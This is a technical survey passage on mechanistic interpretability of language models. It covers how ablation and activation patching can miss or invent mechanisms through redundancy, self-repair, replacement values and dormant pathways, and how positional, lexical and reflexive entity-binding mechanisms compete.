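A researcher who ablated only the combined group would think it had no influence. Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Guessing would score about 50% if both labels were equally common, so this model could barely do the task. However, the effects had the same directions in all six combinations of model and rule family. The roles also depend on the task, since one group of cancellers helped the model produce correct antonyms.

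### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

They consider two explanations. Induction may help some heads learn something more useful, after which they abandon induction. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for FV heads that never had high induction scores. The second doesn't easily explain why FV heads with low induction scores matter so much for few-shot learning.

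This order does not show that FV heads need induction heads to develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) tested whether they do by changing the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of consecutive tokens had already occurred in the same context, they excluded the pair's second token from the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens and removed most of the incentive to learn induction.

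At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained one. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. The choice of excluded tokens caused the loss of copying. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with equally many tokens excluded at random repeated 93.5% of sequences correctly, against 13.3% for the model with repeats excluded.

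The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5% with suppressed copying and 20.6% with normal training. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, accuracy was 22.1% with suppressed copying and 15.1% with normal training. Both models learned to do these tasks at about the same time, and FV heads still formed.

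So FV heads do not seem to require strong induction heads, even if induction heads often turn into FV heads in normal training. A weaker dependence is still possible, because the altered training reduced copying without eliminating it. The main comparison also used only one random seed per condition, although Şahin and colleagues found similar trends in further runs and in a larger model.

### Two strategies that share a layer

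In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a network in which one strategy replaces another. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two images with their labels, then a third image to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept its label throughout training.

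Suppose that during training, character X always has label 24 and character Y always has label 25. Given X–24, Y–25 and another X, the network could output 24 either by copying the label of the matching image in the prompt or by using the association it learned in training. Singh and colleagues separated these strategies by swapping the labels in the prompt to X–25 and Y–24. In-context learning then leads to 25, while the association from training leads to 24.

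In-context learning dominated early in training, coexisted with a second strategy between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and eventually disappeared. In the strategy that replaced it, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*, the network used what it had memorised to choose between the labels in the prompt. This strategy hardly worked unless the right label was in the prompt, so it did not rely on memory alone.

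Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it. In the in-context strategy, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads and attach each image to the label after it. The second layer can then find the label whose image matches the new one, as an induction head does. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to the label instead. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into a typical representation of its character, though they could not verify this directly.

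They tested the division of labour by combining weights from different points in training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except in versions from very early in training. When they held the first layer fixed at a given point in training, later changes to the rest of the network made little difference. The switch between strategies therefore happens in the first layer.

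The shared layer also means that learning one strategy makes the other easier to learn. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that required in-context learning, and it learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the other strategy. The strategies also compete, since in-context learning did not emerge in networks that had already fully learned the other strategy.

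Singh and colleagues capture both effects in a small mathematical model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

E₁ is the error of a mechanism with parts a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of one with parts d, b and c. Each part is a list of numbers, and a mechanism works only when all three of its parts are right. Because the mechanisms share b and c, learning those parts for one helps the other. The last term, in which ⊗ multiplies every number in a by every number in d, penalises having a and d at the same time. If μ is above zero, only the second mechanism can bring the loss to zero. When d is much longer than a, and so slower to learn, the first mechanism appears quickly and then fades.

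When μ = 0, the faster mechanism stays. This suggested that in-context learning would persist if it were as accurate as the competing mechanism. Matching the two images of a character had been difficult because they usually differed, so Singh and colleagues made them identical. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

### Why separateness comes in degrees

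Ablating whole layers would distinguish Singh and colleagues' two strategies poorly, because both strategies need both layers. The experiments support describing the network either as two mechanisms with a common copying stage or as one copying mechanism with two ways of finding the label. Specifying which steps the strategies share is more informative. They share the steps that find and copy a label, but not the step that prepares the labels for the search.

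The copying heads in Llama-2-7B are closer to being separate, and those in Pythia-6.9B seem to lie between the two cases. How separate two mechanisms look also depends on how abstractly one defines them. FV heads differ from heads that match exact tokens, but some heads perform a more abstract kind of induction, completing patterns such as ABA whatever A and B are. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between these *symbolic induction heads* and FV heads.

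The same paper tested how the two are related in Gemma 2-2B. Without examples, the model completed 1% of ABA patterns and 11% of ABB patterns correctly. Adding a function vector raised these scores to 86% and 89%. With the function vector in place, ablating seven symbolic induction heads reduced the ABA score to 65% but left the ABB score at 89%. The vector could apparently replace everything these heads contributed to ABB, but only part of what they contributed to ABA. Ablating nine heads that use the rule to produce the answer reduced the scores to 13% and 29%, so both patterns still depended heavily on the same final stage.

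## Why ablations can miss or invent a mechanism

Feucht and colleagues think that Llama-2-7B has two groups of copying heads, each of which is enough to copy an English word. If so, the copying is *overdetermined*, and an ablation can miss both groups because removing either one alone changes nothing. An ablation can also falsely suggest a mechanism by changing the output through a route that the model does not normally use.

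### Two routes that are each enough

Suppose a model can produce the right word through either route A or route B. Each route alone puts the right word 3.8 logits ahead of the next most likely word. Together they put it only 4.0 logits ahead, because a later component saturates, meaning its output stops growing once its input is large enough.

| Routes intact | Lead of the right word | Loss from the ablation |
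|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | none |
| B only | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A only | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 4.0 |

A researcher who ablates one route at a time and ignores losses below 0.5 logits will discard both routes. Ablating them together reveals the redundancy, because the joint loss is 4.0 logits while the two single losses add up to only 0.4. If each route had contributed 2 logits independently, the single losses would have added up to the joint loss. Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, because two routes that each add 2 logits could both look dispensable if the right word stays ahead when either one is removed, even though neither is redundant.

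In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation, which underlies most interventions. In this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the breaking depends on neither throw. Tests that remove one thing at a time will therefore miss both causes.

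It is unclear how often language models have simultaneous overdetermination, where several components are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Wang and colleagues also think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components, but that redundancy is more likely on a narrow subtask. In Mueller's example of a narrow task, a component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both help to predict a country's name, and more varied prompts would be needed to tell them apart.

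Testing every combination is impossible, because GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components one at a time, and recommends activating components in runs where they are inactive. In the example above, with both routes off, restoring either one raises the lead from 0 to 3.8, so this test detects both.

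Wang and colleagues devised a check for circuits that may have left out a redundant route. They remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, then compare the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If C contains only route A, removing A leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with 3.8 logits. The circuit for indirect object identification did well when K, the set of heads removed, was random or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for the worst K found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The model evidently has ways of favouring the right name that the 26-head circuit lacks.

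### Effects that disappear along a chain

Mueller also warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects the output, A must affect the output. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

The same can happen in a network if component A activates both B, which raises a logit by 2, and D, which lowers it by 2. Ablating A changes B and D but not the output. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will drop A, and B will seem to have no cause.

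Mueller found a case like this in how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activity as the target instead of the model's answer. This revealed a chain from features that detect individual numbers, through ones that detect sequences of numbers, to ones that detect increasing sequences.

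Measuring effects on intermediate components as well as on the output detects this problem. It also picks up incidental details, such as a feature for numbers inside citations, so Mueller recommends searching on varied data and evaluating the result on separate, controlled data.

### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 Small's backup name movers are an example of components that compensate for others. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the regular name movers, then looking for the heads with the most direct influence on the answer, from which they selected eight. In the unaltered model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject's name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too much on any of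 them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and compared two quantities for each layer. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

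In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer directly adds 2 logits, ablating it lowers the final logit by only about 0.6. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work that expresses the same relation:

change in logit difference ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

Here self-repair would be 1.4 logits. The same paper reports that self-repair for one of the regular name movers grew as the researchers fine-tuned a model on the IOI task, so further training can change how much an ablation underestimates a head's contribution.

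McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after they ablated layer 18. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. This second effect accounted for more of the compensation when they ablated deeper layers, and for almost all of it when they ablated layer 23 of 32.

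Reduced suppression can shrink an ablation's effect without a second route to the answer, which matters when counting mechanisms. Suppose one component adds 3 logits and a later one always subtracts half of what it receives, leaving a net contribution of 1.5. Ablating the first component removes its 3 logits but also the subtraction of 1.5, so the total effect is half the direct effect even though no other component has taken over its job.

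*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most self-repair works this way. It reports that Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed part of self-repair to late neurons that oppose an earlier head, and part to the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can amplify whatever remains after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

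Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner with the same wording except for one altered fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting them, the researchers moved their activations in steps towards the values they take on the partner statement. On this scale, a dose λ of 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 is the partner's value. They then measured the contribution E of later units and fitted

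E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. The measured contributions instead followed roughly straight lines. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

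Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The researchers therefore regard the reported backup as the release of opposition already present in the unaltered model.

The result is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a head can respond gradually and still copy the name through a separate mechanism. After all, four of the eight backups already resembled name movers before the ablation. Apart from the IOI test, the study covers only one task, with units chosen for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

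Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. If the two differ, they can repeat the search for mechanisms in the ablated model. They can also vary the strength of the intervention to see whether the compensation starts suddenly or was already present.

### The choice of replacement value

Ablation can also make a component look important for the wrong reason. Suppose head A raises the logit of every name by 5 in every sentence, while head B raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 in the sentence under study and by 0 on average over sentences with other names.

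| Replacement | Loss in Mary's logit without A | Loss in Mary's logit without B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Average output | 0 | 2 |

A ranks first under zero ablation, but B ranks first under mean ablation. The 5 logits do not show that A helps to choose between the names.

The disagreement also appears in real models. In an informal test on Gemma 2-2B, setting one head's output to zero cut the activity of a feature for repeated words by 57%, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Replacing the head's output with its average instead raised the activity by 7%.

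Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows why zero may do more than remove information. A replacement value v corresponds to the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the neuron's average over the two paired statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Replacing the value with 2 gives a dose of 0 and removes the neuron's information about the answer. Replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement itself would.

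The mean can overshoot as well. If the dataset's mean is 2 and the neuron's values on another pair are 2.6 and 2.4, the dose for that pair is −5. The mean may also be a value that the network never produces. Mueller cites two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their mean is the circle's centre.

Repeating an ablation with different replacement activations, such as zero, the mean and activations from other inputs, shows whether the ranking of components depends on the replacement. It also helps to look at the effect on each prompt, since an average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual prompts.

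### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activation instead of the whole activation, because one component may carry several kinds of information. Patching a single direction creates another way to get a false positive.

Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1 and the model should output x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, x and 0, and the output is h₁ + 2h₃. Only h₁ contributes to the output. The second unit also equals x but has no effect on the output. The third could affect the output but is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway.

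We patch from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction (0, 1, 1). The hidden values of the two runs differ by (−2, −2, 0), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (0, −1, −1). Adding it changes the hidden values from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the same as if the patch had changed h₁. But h₁ is still 1, so the change in output came entirely from the dormant unit.

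Researchers found a similar direction in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small outside the IOI circuit. Patching this direction between sentences that differed in whether the repeated name came first or second lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, while patching the entire block raised it by about 0.4. In ordinary runs, the block's output contained little information about the names' positions. Researchers even found an effective direction in a block with random weights.

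Ahmad and colleagues note a published dispute over this interpretation. According to the reply, intuitive, desirable explanations can also meet the definition of such an illusion, and the practical cases are artefacts of how the researchers trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. A direction that works may be enough for controlling the output, but a working patch alone doesn't show that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

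Patching the whole component is a simple check. In the example, replacing all of h₂ and h₃ gives (1, −1, 0), and the output stays at 1. Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. In GPT-2 Small, removing that part made the patch about 3.3 times weaker, although it should have made no difference.

### Higher accuracy in another language

An intervention can also improve a score by changing something that the score does not measure. Earlier work proposed that language-specific information in a model's middle layers interferes with reasoning, and that suppressing it there should help the model solve problems in many languages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) tested such interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages.

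They estimated the language directions from translations of other problems, then weakened the activation along these directions in the middle layers and strengthened it in the late ones. The table compares the unaltered model with the most accurate version of the intervention and the version under which the model most often answered correctly in the question's language.

| Intervention | Right answer | Question's language | Both |
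|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Editing ten directions raised accuracy by almost 3 points, but nearly a fifth of the responses were no longer in the question's language. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell by almost 9 points. Of 37 versions, 12 improved accuracy and only three improved this combined score. The gain from editing one direction may also be partly luck, since Punglia and colleagues selected that version on the same problems they used to evaluate it.

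They then changed the language without intervening on the model's activations, leaving each question as it was but putting the worked examples and the answer cue into English or Chinese. Over nine other languages, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 points with Chinese, while the share of responses in the question's language fell by 65 and 95 points. A change of language is therefore enough to produce a gain of similar size. Part of the reason may be that a language that needs fewer tokens lets the model finish its response, since 78.8% of the unaltered model's Telugu responses reached the length limit.

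The edit also left some language information in place. After the researchers completely removed the estimated directions from a layer, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language from what remained with over 99.7% accuracy.

Scoring each response on every requirement of the task reveals this kind of false success. The altered prompts are a useful control because they reproduce the suspected side effect without the intervention.

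### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model answers "Google" if it copies the prompt and "Apple" if it recalls the fact. GPT-2 Small favoured the factual answer in only about 4% of 10,000 prompts.

In GPT-2 Small, the two heads that pushed most strongly towards the fact are the same two that Wang and colleagues call negative name movers. Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Later work calls this an ablation, but it strengthens the heads. When Ortu and colleagues actually ablated the two GPT-2 Small heads, factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

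The heads attend to the false answer and lower its logit, so the model outputs the fact if it is the next strongest candidate. They do not supply the fact themselves. They may respond specifically to false statements or suppress copying in general. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting true statements in the prompt. Strengthening the heads could suppress correct answers too, which should not happen if they target only falsehoods. The evidence therefore favours general copy suppression. Altering random heads did not produce the same pattern of answers, so the original effect depends on these particular heads.

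Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main result but found that it depends heavily on the prompts. Over half of the original GPT-2 dataset was about vehicles or about computers and electronics. Most of these prompts asked which company makes a product, and the product's name often contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made factual answers the majority in these two categories and a third, internet and telecoms. False answers remained more common in every other category.

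The effect was also weak in Llama 3.1 8B, where the most comparable changes raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. It is unclear whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in this newer model or the method failed to find the right ones.

Changing the wording of the prompt mattered as much as changing the heads. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 Small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention. When they also strengthened the heads, it gave the factual answer on about 64% of all 4,329 prompts. The reported figure of 94% excludes about 1,400 responses that were neither the fact nor the false answer. Suppressing a copy evidently does not guarantee that the model recalls the fact.

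Reporting results by subject would have revealed the uneven effect, and excluding prompts that contain the right answer would have shown how much of the effect depended on the leak. Only prompts with true statements can distinguish here between a mechanism that rejects falsehoods and one that suppresses all copying.

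## Activation patching when several mechanisms act at once

When several mechanisms support the same answer, removing one of them may leave the answer unchanged. Patching can still tell them apart if researchers choose the two inputs so that each candidate mechanism leads to a different answer after the patch. The model's answer then shows which mechanism determined it.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) built such pairs to study *entity binding*, keeping track of what goes with what in a text. To answer "What does Ann love?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie, not jam.

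### One patch, three possible answers

The example uses two prompts that each list who loves what and then ask a question. Patching copies the activation from the model's run on the *counterfactual* prompt into its run on the *original* prompt.

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
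| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without patching, the model should answer "tea" to the original prompt and "pie" to the counterfactual. The researchers save the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. They copy it into the same place in the original run. The later layers then retrieve an answer from the original list, and which answer they retrieve depends on what the saved state specifies.

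- With a *positional* mechanism, it specifies the second clause, where Ann appeared in the counterfactual. The second clause of the original gives "jam".
- With a *lexical* mechanism, it specifies the name "Ann". In the original Ann loves ale, which gives "ale".
- With a *reflexive* mechanism, it contains a pointer to the word "pie" itself. That word also occurs in the original, which gives "pie".

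If the answer is still "tea", the patch had no effect. Without a patch, all three mechanisms lead to the right answer on both prompts.

The reflexive mechanism is useful to a transformer, though it seems roundabout, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. Suppose the model reads that Tim loves tea and is then asked "Who loves tea?" A lexical mechanism would need the token "Tim" to carry the information that Tim goes with tea, but "Tim" comes before "tea". The token "tea" can, however, carry a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" occurs again in the question, the model can fetch the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follow it to "Tim".

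### Which mechanism prevails

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed ten tasks, such as remembering which object is in which box or who played which music on which instrument. All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma 2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each a set of things that belong together, such as Ann and ale.

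The positional mechanism prevailed when it pointed to the first or last group in the list. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2-2B's answers, and the other two mechanisms took over. As the direction of attention would suggest, the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it came in between.

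Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. The model seems to represent position imprecisely in the middle of a long list, so it may return the ninth or eleventh item instead of the tenth.

Earlier studies found that position explained retrieval well, but the ones with the best evidence used lists of only two or three groups. Such lists have hardly any middle, so they could not reveal the other mechanisms. The number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text, because the results changed little when Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list.

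As with discriminating inputs, the result shows which mechanism prevails when they conflict, but not whether the model needs each of them when they agree. Some evidence on this comes from another experiment, which used unpatched prompts from the box task and blocked the queried word's attention to earlier parts of the list in Gemma 2-2B. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 to the word's earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90% even with attention to all the listed items blocked in every layer.

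The 90% is good evidence for the lexical mechanism, which needs only the queried word, not its place in the list. One would expect the drop to 6% if the model has to fetch a pointer, but the block may also have cut off information about position.

### A pointer or the answer itself

The model may answer "pie" because the saved state contains a pointer to "pie", or because the model had already retrieved "pie" and the patch copied the finished answer. To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, which does not occur in the original list. A copied answer would make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no match in that list.

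When patched at the layer used in the main experiments, Gemma 2-2B did not answer "cod" and relied on the blurred position instead. The same patch at the next layer did make it answer "cod". The model can therefore output a word that is missing from the prompt, so the first result must have another explanation.

The control also matters for choosing the layer, because patching one layer too late would transfer finished answers, and a researcher would count all of them as evidence for the reflexive mechanism.

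### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the model's answers after a patch. Let P, L and R be the numbers of the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. In the example above, P = 2, L = 1 and R = 3. The predicted logit of the candidate answer in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex[L] × 1{i = L} + w_ref[R] × 1{i = R}

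N is a bell curve centred on P with standard deviation σ, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism thus supports a whole neighbourhood of groups, while the other two support one group each. The lexical and reflexive weights can differ from group to group. The width of the bell curve also varies along the list of n groups:

σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

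With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. For each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, the researchers ran 150 patches, turned the logits of the 20 candidates into probabilities, and averaged them. They used 70% of the combinations to fit the formula and half of the rest to test it.

The score is 1 minus the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. The scores below are for Gemma 2-2B on the music task, in which each group has three members.

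| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

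The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Dropping the lexical term barely changes the score when the answer comes first in its group, and dropping the reflexive term barely changes it when the answer comes last, which agrees with the patching results. The full formula scores between 0.92 and 0.95 for Gemma 2-2B on a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks.

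The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 makes the extra mechanisms look more necessary than they are. The exact-position formula puts all its probability on one group, so it scores poorly whenever the model picks a neighbouring one. Spreading that probability over nearby groups raises the average to about 0.76 without adding any mechanism. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from describing the positional mechanism better, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the rest.

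The score of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers, because the researchers fitted it to averaged distributions. Suppose a patch makes the model answer "jam" with certainty on half of the prompts and "ale" with certainty on the other half. The average gives each word 50%. A formula that always gives each word 50% would score a perfect 1, but it wouldn't help predict the answer to a particular prompt. For the same reason, a good fit cannot show whether the model weighs several mechanisms on each prompt or uses different ones on different prompts.

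### Dividing the inputs between explanations

The formula builds on an idea from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger's *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). They assigned each input to one explanation instead of adding up the contributions of several. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and tested candidate descriptions of what it had computed by each layer. For example, it could have already added X and Y but not Z, or it could still represent the three numbers separately. In the middle layers, neither description fitted all inputs, but dividing the inputs between descriptions accounted for more inputs at a high level of accuracy than using a single description.

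They made the same comparison on a task in which GPT-2 Small had to evaluate logical expressions. Single descriptions perfectly fitted at most about half of the 64 possible inputs, while some combinations of two perfectly fitted 75% or 88%.

They report both accuracy and the share of inputs covered, because a description with no intermediate steps is always accurate. For example, "The network turns these three numbers into their sum" is true of every input but doesn't explain how the network computes the sum. A combination of descriptions is better than a single one only if it covers more inputs at the same accuracy.

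Even then, the descriptions may not correspond to separate mechanisms. Representing X, Y and Z separately and having computed X + Y are successive stages of one procedure. If the network reaches the second stage at an earlier layer on some inputs than on others, two descriptions will fit a middle layer better than one, even though there is only one mechanism.

### Longer texts and other architectures

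Real documents seldom list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in the box task they gave Gemma 2-2B. The pattern of answers after patching hardly changed as the text grew to about ten times its original length, though the lexical mechanism weakened and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common.

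The positional information also became more blurred. With 500 tokens between groups, or about 10,000 tokens in all, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often fail to use facts in the middle of long texts. The explanation seems plausible, but the experiment covers only one small model and one task.

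The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how a model represents word order. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching on 22 models with 20-group lists. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is a common method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Thirteen of the models use it the same way in every layer, and the other nine are hybrids, which change its settings or omit it in some layers. The table shows how often the patched answers of four models followed each mechanism.

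| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Standard | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Standard | 22.5% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 43.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Hybrid | 12.7% | 15.1% | 25.4% | 6.5% | 40.3% |

The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every standard model, while either the lexical or the reflexive one was the most common in every hybrid. These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that differed only in their attention layers. Restricting half of the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the share of positional answers (17.6% without the restriction, 19.4% with it). Also removing RoPE from the layers that see the whole text reduced the share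 to 10.0%. The first studies of these mechanisms covered only standard models, so their conclusions about position do not carry over to newer designs.

In the table, between 6.5% and 43.2% of answers matched neither the original answer nor any of the three predictions. Some of these are probably near misses by the positional mechanism, which would make its true share larger than the table shows. But answers produced by a fourth mechanism would also fall into this group.

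The balance of mechanisms helps to predict behaviour, though imperfectly. When a long text contained several values to report, the small model without RoPE in its wide-ranging layers scored 80.8% and the standard model scored 35.0%. The standard model did better when the task was to pick out one of four similar labels, scoring 84.6% against 57.4% when the labels shared two of their four words. This would make sense if the model without RoPE in those layers searches mainly by content and so confuses similar labels. However, the model that restricted half of its layers but kept RoPE everywhere also did worse than the standard one, scoring 75.4%, although it had not shifted away from position.

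All these tests use lists in which each item belongs to one group. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) points out that it remains open whether the same mechanisms work in text that describes several relations for each person or thing over several sentences. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have more sophisticated mechanisms, since they succeed on a binding task that the smaller models it examines fail.

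### Finding the part of an activation that a mechanism uses

Patching the whole state at the last token transfers the position, the name and the pointer together. To change only one of them, researchers have to find the directions that encode it, which span a *subspace*.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* for this purpose. They illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden values are

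h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The inputs p = 0 and q = 1 give the hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), whose sum is 0.60, so the answer is "false". Changing p to 1 should make it "true". But copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1 gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false", because each hidden value contains some of p and some of q.

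The information about p lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Copying only the part of the activation along this direction gives (0.60, 1.28). The two values add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". This works even if q is 0 in the run that supplies the activation, because the copied part contains only information about p.

In general, if h is the activation being changed and s is the one from the other run, the patched activation is

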